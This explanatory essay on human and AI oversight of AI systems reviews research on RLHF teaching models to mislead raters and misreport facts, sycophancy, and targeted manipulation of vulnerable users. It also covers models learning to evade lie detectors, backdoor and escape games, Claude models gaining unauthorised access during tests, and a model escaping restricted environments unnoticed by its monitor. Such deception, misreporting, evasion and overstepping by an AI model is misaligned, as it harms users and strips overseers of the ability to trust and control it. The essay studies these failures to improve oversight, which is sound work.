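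An assistant may also fail to challenge the person it is helping. Harari (2026), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, examined 17,930 conversation turns from trials of a GPT-4o agent that helped people reflect on their careers. The agent kept to rules that were easy to check, such as a limit on the length of its replies, but almost never followed its instruction to challenge people gently. A missing challenge leaves no visible trace, so a user would have no reason to notice.

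"Run the analysis both ways and report both estimates" is much easier to check than "Consider both sides", which is the kind of instruction that agent ignored. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) recommends a standing instruction that makes the agent state its choices, explain why a competent analyst might choose differently, and report how the conclusion would change under the alternatives. The cooperative's four choices had two options each, so an agent could run all 16 possible analyses. If 15 of them passed the board's threshold, the choices would hardly matter, but if eight did, the board would know that the data had not settled the question. Bertran and colleagues found that AI analysts can reproduce much of the spread seen among human teams at low cost, so an agent could run more than 16 analyses. Someone still has to notice that each choice exists, because if the agent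 made a fifth choice without reporting it, none of the runs would test the alternative.

Organisations can also remove some judgement calls in advance. The cooperative's board could have defined productivity before anyone opened the data. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), the conclusions of the model GLM-5.2 differed by 88 percentage points depending on whether the framing of a health question fitted or opposed prior expectations. Clearer instructions left the model less room to choose, and the gap fell to 72 points when the prompt specified which effect to estimate and to 54 when it also identified the variables measured after the exposure. An auditor could similarly decide what counts as overreach before reading about the configuration file.

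KIberblick also suggests recording which alternatives the agent proposed and which ones the person examined. The record should come from the conversation log rather than from memory, because only 15% of participants mentioned the agent when they explained their choices. It would let a second auditor go straight to the choices the first had accepted without asking for an alternative, though it would not make anyone less susceptible. An organisation could also compare records across audits to find out whether forty teams had chosen the same measure independently or had all taken it from the same model.

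## When training rewards outputs that only look right

Human approval often helps shape an AI's preferences during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer usually trains a separate reward model to predict which of two outputs people will prefer, then trains the AI to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If people keep making the same mistake when comparing outputs, the reward model learns to predict that mistake and gives higher scores to outputs that cause it.

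Suppose the AI can answer a question in two ways, one wrong but convincing and the other right but awkward. Raters prefer the wrong answer in 60% of comparisons. A standard reward model gives each answer a score *r* so that the gap between the scores matches the raters' choices:

*r*(wrong) − *r*(right) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.405

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what training does with such a gap. Developers usually reward high scores but penalise the AI for moving too far from its original behaviour. If *β* is the strength of training relative to that penalty, then in the ideal case:

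new odds of the wrong answer = old odds × *e*^(0.405*β*) = old odds × 1.5^*β*

An AI that started out giving the wrong answer 20% of the time would give it 27% of the time at *β* = 1, 65% at *β* = 5 and 94% at *β* = 10. At *β* = 10, it would rarely give the right answer, even though raters preferred that answer in two out of five comparisons.

Suppose an assistant helps the raters a little, so that the wrong answer wins only 45% of comparisons. At *β* = 10, the AI would give the wrong answer about 3% of the time. Training exaggerates whatever most raters prefer, so an assistant that makes raters slightly better or slightly worse can change which answer training favors.

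Real questions have many possible answers, and raters firmly reject some of the wrong ones. Shapira and colleagues show that a few firm rejections can outweigh mild approval of many convincing errors, in which case weak training moves a model towards the truth. Stronger training gives more weight to the highest-scoring answers, so it can still end up favouring a few very convincing errors.

### An experiment with time-limited judges

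*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect on people. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The researchers gave 35 evaluators the story and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote programs for difficult algorithmic problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases.

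For the story questions, the researchers trained one reward model on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from different models, and another on people's verdicts on arguments about these stories. For the programs, they imitated human checking with an automatic rule that rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. They chose two because people in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

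| | Stories, general reward | Stories, task-specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong human verdicts | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs people approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct. The last row compares how convincing the model's wrong outputs were before and after training, using only items it got wrong both times.

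The evaluators put in the effort, using the full three minutes on stories and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's. But the trained model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

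When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. That suggests the reward was the cause, but there were serious problems with how the researchers built it.

### What the judge could not see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code and reran part of the experiment. They found that the training code cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, about 86% to 88% of the questions had become unanswerable, so the AI could rarely work out the right answer. The reward models were not given the stories, so they had no way to identify a right answer.

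Chandna and colleagues gave the full story to both the AI and the general reward model, and replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the story again but kept Llama 3.1, the model learned little, though its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose. The original result may therefore depend partly on the older model.

They did not rerun the other two set-ups or repeat the tests with people. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the prompts and limited the model's output to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs. Wen's team told them it had limited the information on purpose, since real raters often can't read everything either.

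People approved more wrong outputs after training, and the criticism does not change that. But the story experiment shows what can happen when a reward has almost no connection to the truth, so its figures are a poor guide to ordinary training. The experiment also did not test the case that matters most for scalable oversight, in which the AI has the evidence and the judge does not. Neither the AI nor the judge could see enough of the story in the original set-up, and both could in the corrected one.

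In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of training with a shopping chatbot. The chatbot could read a table of each product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. A larger AI model played the customer and rated the chatbot as soon as the conversation ended. As training went on, the ratings rose but customers' purchases got worse.

In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), the same research group measured what the trained chatbot told customers. When the cheapest product lacked a feature the customer wanted, a Llama 3 chatbot claimed the product had it 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterwards. When the table didn't show whether the product had the feature, such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The models were small and the customer was simulated, but training still taught the chatbot to misreport facts it had.

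### Flattery

A rater may also prefer an answer because it agrees with the user. Researchers call an AI model's tendency to agree with users sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

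They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies produced more flattery on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and less on the others. An average across all questions can therefore hide the many on which optimisation increases flattery.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer a reply that agrees with it. They haven't tested this. If they are right, an engineer who asked an agent for a particular design would be a poor choice to rate the result.

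In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

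OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the user feedback. It began withdrawing the model three days later. The trial was a weak check because it measured much the same thing the training had rewarded.

Sycophancy can also make a model's answers unreliable when an auditor questions it. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model may treat a question such as "are you sure?" as a sign that its first answer was wrong, and give in even when the person is mistaken. An auditor can't tell from the reply whether the model found an error or just gave in. If an assistant withdraws a warning when challenged, the auditor still needs to check the code.

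### Training an assistant on auditors' ratings

The same thing could happen to an assistant if its developer trains it on how satisfied auditors are. An auditor who rates a review straight after reading it can see which reported faults were real and how much time the false alarms wasted. The auditor can't see the faults the assistant left out, so those don't lower the rating.

Suppose an auditor gives 1 point for a real fault, −1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a clear, reassuring summary that finds nothing wrong. If the assistant suspects a fault with probability *p* of being real, its expected scores are:

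report the fault: *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

reassure the auditor: 0.5

Reporting a possible fault earns a higher expected rating than reassurance only when *p*, the probability that the fault is real, is above 0.75. Training would therefore favour silence about a fault that is 70% likely to be real. If the auditor instead rates the review a month later and gives −10 for reassurance about code that turned out to be faulty, the expected rating for reassurance becomes 0.5(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, and reporting earns more whenever *p* is above 0.12. The numbers are invented, but they show how an assistant could shift from exposing faults to reassuring people even if every auditor rates it in good faith.

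The shopping chatbot is the closest evidence for such a drift. Its customers relied on it for facts they could not see, much as auditors rely on an assistant, and training made it more likely to give them good news. The effect may be weaker for auditors, who have more opportunity to check than those customers did. It should be strongest on the work they find hardest to check, where the assistant's help would otherwise be most useful.

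An assistant might also learn to reassure only some auditors. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. A developer who tested such an assistant on a few sceptical auditors would probably miss the problem.

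### Why this needs no intention to deceive

An AI can produce misleading work without wanting anything from the auditor. Training makes highly rated outputs more likely, regardless of why people rated them highly. An AI could write a misleading program because similar programs passed the raters' tests, without recognizing that the program is faulty or seeing the rater as someone to fool.

A model that intends to deceive is a different problem from one that learns to give answers that only look right because raters reward them. A deceptive model might conceal a goal during training and give honest answers whenever it expects a careful check, so more accurate ratings would not necessarily remove that goal. They should help with the second kind of model, because it would then score better for being right, as happened when Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness.

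The two problems may also need different detectors. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Similar probes had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage its code. On the model from the new experiment, the probe did little better than chance, possibly because the model's activations did not represent its programs as wrong.

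The shopping chatbot, by contrast, had not become much more confused about the products, according to Liang and colleagues, who estimated its beliefs from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. But its statements no longer reflected what it apparently believed. The researchers call this "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech made without regard for the truth. A detector that reads a model's internal state has a better chance here, because that state still contains the facts the model misreports.

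### Rewarding work that someone can verify

One remedy is to reward an AI critic for finding independently confirmed faults, much as OpenAI did with the planted bugs in CriticGPT's training. But planted bugs can reliably reward the critic only for finding the kinds of fault that people know how to plant. Automatic tests can confirm other faults, but weak tests again reward outputs that only look right. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, a programming model learned to pass two easy tests, and people who ran similar tests then mistook its incorrect programs for correct ones.

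Developers can also train an AI to give answers that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI with school-level mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They first trained a model only to get the right answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable. People given 45 seconds per solution got worse at judging them.

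They then trained a large model, the prover, together with a much smaller one, the verifier:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover receives a role, either "helpful" or "sneaky". The helpful prover earns its reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and the sneaky prover for incorrect ones.
3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start another round.

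Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. The helpful prover solved more problems correctly, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were correct more often than the original model's and just as easy to judge. People got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that these subtly wrong solutions could help train AI critics, which would reduce the need for people to invent faults.

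The helpful prover was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a drop in accuracy that the researchers call a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes training one model to solve the problem and another to translate its solution into a form that is easy to check. The translator has to keep the solver's answer and any mistakes an auditor needs to see, so Kim and Lee design the training to favour faithful translations.

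The bigger limitation is that Kirchner and colleagues knew the right answer to every problem. When they rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, they found no clear improvement in people's judgements. The method also failed when the verifier was far too small or as large as the prover. For work that nobody can mark reliably, developers would have to hope that training on mathematics carries over, which the experiment did not test.

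### Rating after the consequences are known

Raters who have seen what happened have less need to trust the AI's account. Liang and colleagues tested this in the shopping experiment by simulating the customer's purchase and showing the rater whether the product had the required feature before asking for a rating. They trained one chatbot on these later ratings and another on immediate ones, using AI raters for both, and then tested the two chatbots with 200 people.

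| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| People's rating after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People's rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received equally good immediate ratings, although one left people much worse off. The simulation can be imperfect as long as the AI cannot improve the simulated outcome by changing what it tells the customer.

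A simulation has to include the consequence that matters. Checking a television's resolution takes one look at a table. But a simulation would expose a security fault in new login code only if it included the right attack, and whoever could supply that attack might already have found the fault. Waiting for real consequences avoids this problem, but some faults cause damage years later. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of cause and effect would need more elaborate simulations.

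### Using lie detectors to direct closer checks

A developer may have a few experts who can reliably recognise a false answer, but not enough to check everything. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies using a lie detector to choose which answers they check. The detector scores each answer, and suspicious ones go to a trusted, expensive rater while the rest go to a cheaper rater who is easier to fool. The AI then trains on the combined ratings.

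An AI trained with a lie detector may learn to be honest or to tell lies that the detector misses. In a variant of this training that simply penalised suspicious answers, the model lied more when the detector caught a smaller share of lies.

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested the method on models with up to 405 billion parameters. Their detector was a probe that read the model's internal activations, and they set it to catch 99% of the lies in the training data. After training, the rate of undetected lies was 34% for the smallest Llama model, which has one billion parameters, and 14% for the largest.

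The trend is encouraging, but 14% is still high. If the detector had caught 99% of the trained model's lies, at most 1% of the model's answers could have been undetected lies. The detector must therefore have missed a much larger share of lies after training, either because the model had learned to evade it or because the model's own lies differed from the prewritten ones in the data.

False alarms can also create too much work for the trusted raters. A detector trained on the same kind of data as the task, and set to catch 90% of lies, wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest answers from a Llama model and 1.9% from a Qwen model. Detectors trained on other datasets flagged 3.7% to 14% for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen. For every 10,000 honest answers from the Qwen model, the raters could therefore have to check as many as 6,700 unnecessarily, instead of 190. Developers would often have to use a detector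 trained on other data, because they may have no reliable examples of lies for the task they care about.

Hollinsworth and colleagues describe their test as somewhat contrived, because a monitor that read the conversation could spot every lie more easily than the probe. They did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps that a monitor can also read. A lie detector would probably miss errors that the AI does not recognise as errors, such as a bug in a program that passes every test the raters run.

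## How assisted auditing changes the reliability of the whole check

Organisations often put a human check behind an AI one. Suppose an AI filter examines everything a coding agent produces and misses 10% of the faults, and a person then reviews whatever the filter passes. A fault gets through only if both miss it:

share of faults that get through = Pr(filter misses) × Pr(person misses | filter misses)

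The last term should come from the correction rate on faults the filter missed, which was 36.7% for unassisted raters in the study by Shi and colleagues and 20.6% for those who saw an AI's candidate answers. Using the unassisted raters' overall error rate of 37.5% instead would give 0.10 × 0.375, or 3.75% of faults let through, but that rate is an average over all items, including the many that are also easy for the AI.

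| Figure used for the person | Share of the filter's misses the person catches | Faults that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error rate | 62.5% | 3.75% |
| Correction rate, unassisted | 36.7% | 6.3% |
| Correction rate, with candidate answers | 20.6% | 7.9% |

This illustration borrows rates that Shi and colleagues measured on a mixture of tasks, against a model that was answering questions rather than a filter looking for faults in code. Still, the gap is large. Without human review, 10% of faults would get through. The assisted reviewer would catch about a fifth of those, whereas the simple multiplication predicted nearly two-thirds.

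### Why shared errors weaken a second check

Two checks can miss the same fault because the fault is hard for anyone to see, or because the checks depend on the same thing. For example, the reviewer might read a reassuring summary from the filter, or use an assistant that runs on the same model as the filter.

If two checks each miss a share *m* of faults, and *φ* is the correlation between their misses (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always coincide), then:

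share that both miss = *m*² + *φm*(1 − *m*)

If two checks each miss 10% of problems (*m* = 10%) and their errors are independent, together they miss 1%. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of people and models, and 0.60 between those of their Claude and Gemini models. At those correlations, a person and a model would together miss 4.7% of problems, and the two models would miss 6.4%. A person can therefore be a better second check than another AI, even if the person is no more accurate.

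Adding more checks doesn't help catch faults that look sound to all of them. Suppose 3% of faults are like this, and the checks miss the others independently. If each check alone misses 10% of all faults, two together would miss about 3.5% and three about 3.0%, and a fourth would change almost nothing.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied how much AI models share their errors. Simple agreement is a poor measure, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will usually agree even if their errors are unrelated. They therefore used a score that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

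similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Their version also takes into account which wrong answer each model prefers and how strongly. It is 0 when models agree only as much as their accuracy would predict, and higher when they make the same mistakes.

In one experiment, 39 models answered 8,707 difficult questions, and nine models judged the answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Part of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65 and still statistically significant for every judge. One Qwen model, for instance, judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although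 the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%.

A different model therefore helps as a judge only if it makes different mistakes, and such models may be getting harder to find. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes.

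Because the study is correlational, it cannot show why errors converge. It also used multiple-choice questions to measure similarity and covered models that are now old. But the 0.60 correlation between the Claude and Gemini models in the 2026 study suggests that the problem persists. The fact that two models come from different companies is weak evidence that they are independent, so an organisation choosing an assistant should test it on faults that the organisation's existing filter misses.

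### When almost everything is sound

Suppose that one output in 1,000 is faulty, and that a filter flags 80% of faulty outputs and 5% of sound ones. The share of flags that point to a real fault is:

(0.001 × 0.80) / (0.001 × 0.80 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 1.6%

In a million outputs, the filter would raise 50,750 flags, of which 800 would be real. At five minutes per flag, one reviewer would need more than two years of full-time work to check them all. A reviewer who dismissed every flag without looking would be right 98.4% of the time.

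*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "oversight saturation" when agents produce more than their overseers can examine. Repeated requests for approval wear down overseers' attention and lead to reflexive review, which can go on for a long time before a failure reveals it.

An assistant could help by examining the flags first. If it kept 90% of the real ones and dismissed 90% of the false ones, 5,715 would remain, and about one in eight would be real. A person could review that many attentively, but would never see the 80 real faults the assistant had dismissed. The assistant could instead leave every flag in the queue, put the most likely ones first, and attach a test that reproduces the suspected fault. The reviewer would spend less time on each flag and could still sample the ones at the bottom.

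A search at Anthropic shows both the value of AI help and the difficulty of knowing what it missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. The company had scanned about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in July. It had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, but the agent overlooked some. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while assembling files for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident in the missing set.

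Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed them. People spending a minute on each would have needed more than 150,000 hours. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

Finding all four is useful evidence that the search worked, because a search that caught half of such incidents would find all four only 6% of the time. But the people who designed the search already knew what those incidents looked like. Claude was also reviewing transcripts from Claude models, so it may have classified problematic behaviour as normal.

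### When the audited system outgrows the auditor

The borrowed correction rates come from tasks on which people and models were about equally accurate. Oversight is harder when the audited system is much more capable than whoever checks it. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight changes with that gap by having language models play games in which one model acted as a guard and the other tried to defeat it.

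They rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the guard's rating at a game is *G* and its opponent's is *H*, then:

Pr(guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

A guard with the same rating as its opponent has a 50% chance of winning, and a guard rated 400 points lower has about a 9% chance. Engels and colleagues then worked out how each rating rises with general ability, measured by Chatbot Arena scores. They used this to estimate the outcome when the opponent's general ability was 400 points above the guard's.

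The guard would win 13.5% of the time at Mafia, where players try to identify a hidden enemy. It would detect a backdoor in code 10.0% of the time and stop a simulated escape from an AI company 9.4% of the time. In debate, it would pick the right side 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

These estimates already allow for help from intermediate models. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still, much as in the recursive scheme of Leike and colleagues. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Extra steps help only if the game already gives the overseer an advantage. Suppose an overseer and an opponent of equal general ability are evenly matched, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game. Overseeing an opponent 400 points stronger then succeeds 9% of the time in one step, while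 two steps of 200 points succeed 24% × 24%, or about 6%, of the time. If the game instead gives the overseer a 400-point advantage, one step succeeds 50% of the time and two steps succeed 76% × 76%, or about 58%, of the time.

So the design of the check matters more than the number of people or models involved. In debate, greater capability helped the judges but gave the debaters no advantage. In the backdoor game, it helped the attacker more than the guard, but stronger attackers gained mostly by writing backdoors that worked, and their working backdoors were no harder to detect.

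No people took part in these games. The researchers told the models to deceive, and a model that has learned deception in training may behave differently. The backdoors were simpler than real attacks and often obvious to people. The estimates also assume that the fitted lines continue without levelling off and that success at one step doesn't affect the next. The estimates are too fragile to forecast how often human oversight will fail.

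In an assisted audit, the assistant has to judge the audited system correctly, and the auditor has to judge the assistant's help correctly. If each independently succeeds 80% of the time and the auditor has no other way to reach the right verdict, the whole check succeeds 64% of the time (80% × 80%). The check becomes more reliable if the assistant supplies evidence the auditor can verify, because the auditor can then reach the right verdict without relying on the assistant's judgment.

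### Whether people should stay in the check

AI raters already do slightly better than people on some oversight tasks, as Sonnet did in the study by Shi and colleagues, and they will probably improve faster than people. Routing items between people and Sonnet gained nothing on average in that study, so someone who wants the most accurate verdict for the least money could reasonably leave people out.

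Suppose a later AI rater is right on 99% of items, and people correct 20% of its errors but overturn 5% of its right verdicts. If the human verdict is final, then in 10,000 items people will fix 20 errors and introduce 495. That is worthwhile only if an uncorrected error does at least about 25 times as much harm as a wrongly overturned verdict. This may well be true when people are approving a change to a safety monitor, but not when they are rating the style of an essay. The organisation could also investigate the 515 disagreements more closely, which would keep the 20 corrections without automatically accepting the 495 mistakes.

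Human auditors are worth keeping because they make different errors from AI models. Shi and colleagues found that a perfect choice between a person's answer and a model's would be right on 78.1% to 79.1% of the test items, compared with 74.9% for a perfect choice between the two models' answers. People are also needed to check how accurate the AI raters are, because if AI raters supply both the reference answers and the verdicts, an error they all share will count as a correct answer. Both reasons are weaker when people rely too much on the AI, because they then copy its errors.

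A person who stays in the process also needs the means to act. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh studied AI agents in a computational biology laboratory and identified four requirements: the person must know what the system can do, see what it is doing, be able to control it, and have time to intervene. Without these, the person mainly serves to take the blame when something goes wrong. They also argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its failures are harder to notice and people grow complacent.

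### Losing the skill to check

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing AI agents gradually makes people worse at it. The paper builds on the "irony of automation", which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. Operators get less practice as a machine does more of the work, so they are least prepared when they have to take over. A developer who no longer writes or debugs code becomes less familiar with it and starts to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is right because it passes its tests. The paper also warns of a feedback loop in which developers train new models on the judgements of overseers whose skills have declined.

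They recommend deliberate pauses at important decisions, rotation between tasks, training to recognise fatigue, and work that preserves expertise. Their position paper draws on research from many fields but doesn't measure how fast auditors lose skill. Shen and Tamkin provide more direct evidence from randomised experiments in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI ended up worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging. The experiments concern people acquiring a skill, so experienced auditors may lose theirs more slowly.

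Checking work can also build skill, as the improvement among practised fact-checkers at Google DeepMind suggests. They looked for evidence and reached verdicts, but an auditor who spends the same hours approving an assistant's conclusions may get little of that practice.

In October 2026, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield proposed testing whether people understand AI-made research before it proceeds (*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). They note that AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and that Anthropic says Claude leads 26% of its research and development work. A person supervises and approves that work, but can do so without understanding it.

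In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model learns. The people responsible then explain it without help from AI, much as a student defends a thesis. They need to understand the design, implementation and process thoroughly, and the findings well. They don't have to explain things about a model's inner workings that nobody in the field understands. Knowledge can be spread across the team, as long as someone responsible understands each important part.

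If the team fails, it has to stop developing that work and hold back any dependent release until it fixes the problem. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's permission to release anything and require it to withdraw affected releases.

Auditors only need to examine a sample. If a team doesn't understand 20% of its work, ten randomly chosen audits have an 89% chance of exposing at least one failure. They could easily miss a single badly understood change, so the method is better at detecting a general decline than at stopping a particular fault.

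Nobody has yet shown that these audits make AI research safer. People could pass an audit by learning the agent's explanation, including any mistakes in it. Auditors could make that harder by asking what evidence would show the explanation is wrong, or by changing a detail and asking what would follow. Even then, someone who understands how a system works may not notice that it is faulty.

### How institutions rely on human judgement

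The EU's AI Act makes human judgement a legal safeguard. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) summarises Article 14 as requiring that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign this work to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

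These obligations are not yet in force for high-risk systems. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, reports that an amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, which include employment decisions, credit scoring and education. For systems covered by Annex I, the date is now 2 August 2028.

The delay gives organisations time to find out whether their overseers can do what the law expects. A regulator can easily check that a company has appointed and trained someone, but not whether that person would notice an error. Bauer cites a trial in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. *Keeping an Eye on AI* offers a stricter standard, under which oversight is effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe.

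The UK's AI Security Institute has studied whether overseers will still have anything useful to examine. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) draws on 25 expert interviews and concludes that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless developers act. The institute's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, says that existing methods largely work on today's systems but lists more than twenty ways they could degrade. It also warns that some losses could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track the properties oversight depends on.

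By December, tests had shown some of that erosion. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing down any steps, even when they would take a strong student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about six minutes. An auditor who relies on a model's written reasoning would have had none to check for those problems.

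The institute also told models to escape from simulated restricted environments while an AI monitor watched. In the weakest environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs. This was a pre-release version without its usual safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. But a person who reviews only what such a monitor flags would miss the undetected escapes.

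Outside reviewers also have to judge a developer's own safety claims. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

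The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which is useful as criticism but cannot count as an independent check on claims about Claude models.

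METR had much wider access for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, so it could test Anthropic's judgement against more than the company's own summary. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two reviews cover different risks, so wider access may not explain the disagreement.

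### What a reliability claim has to state

An organisation can have a human review every change and still not know how many faults get through. To estimate that, it needs the reviewers' correction rate on faults that its other checks miss. It can measure this by planting known faults in ordinary work and counting how many the reviewers catch, with and without the assistant. Bodkin and colleagues describe a related proposal by Chan and colleagues, called oversight red-teaming, in which an organisation directs an AI to sabotage research and checks whether its oversight systems detect the sabotage. The same exercise could test human reviewers.

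The planted faults must get past the filter, and some must also get past the assistant. Otherwise the test mostly measures whether reviewers accept correct warnings. The test also needs to be fairly large, because distinguishing a correction rate of 37% from 21% takes about 120 faults in each condition by the usual statistical standards. If the filter misses only 10% of planted faults, the organisation has to create about 1,200 to get 120 that pass it. The claim should also list the kinds of fault the organisation planted.

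The organisation should also report what share of the faults missed by the filter the assistant misses too, since this shows how independent the assistant is of the filter. An assistant that misses 10% of all faults but 70% of those the filter missed will add much less to the check than its overall accuracy suggests.

Results from expert reviewers may not apply to beginners, so the claim needs to state the auditors' experience and how well they perform alone. It also needs a date for the next test, because auditors gain or lose skill, grow used to the assistant, and receive new models to check. A result from spring may no longer hold by autumn, particularly if the developer has replaced the coding agent.

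To make an adequate claim, an organisation might report that, in October 2026, twelve experienced engineers working alone caught 44 of 120 planted faults that the filter had passed, and that twelve similar engineers with the assistant caught 25. It would also report that the assistant itself had missed 80 of those faults, and that the organisation will repeat the test by April or whenever it changes a model. If the filter misses 10% of faults, a reader can work out that about 6.3% of all faults get through when engineers work alone and about 7.9% when they use the assistant.
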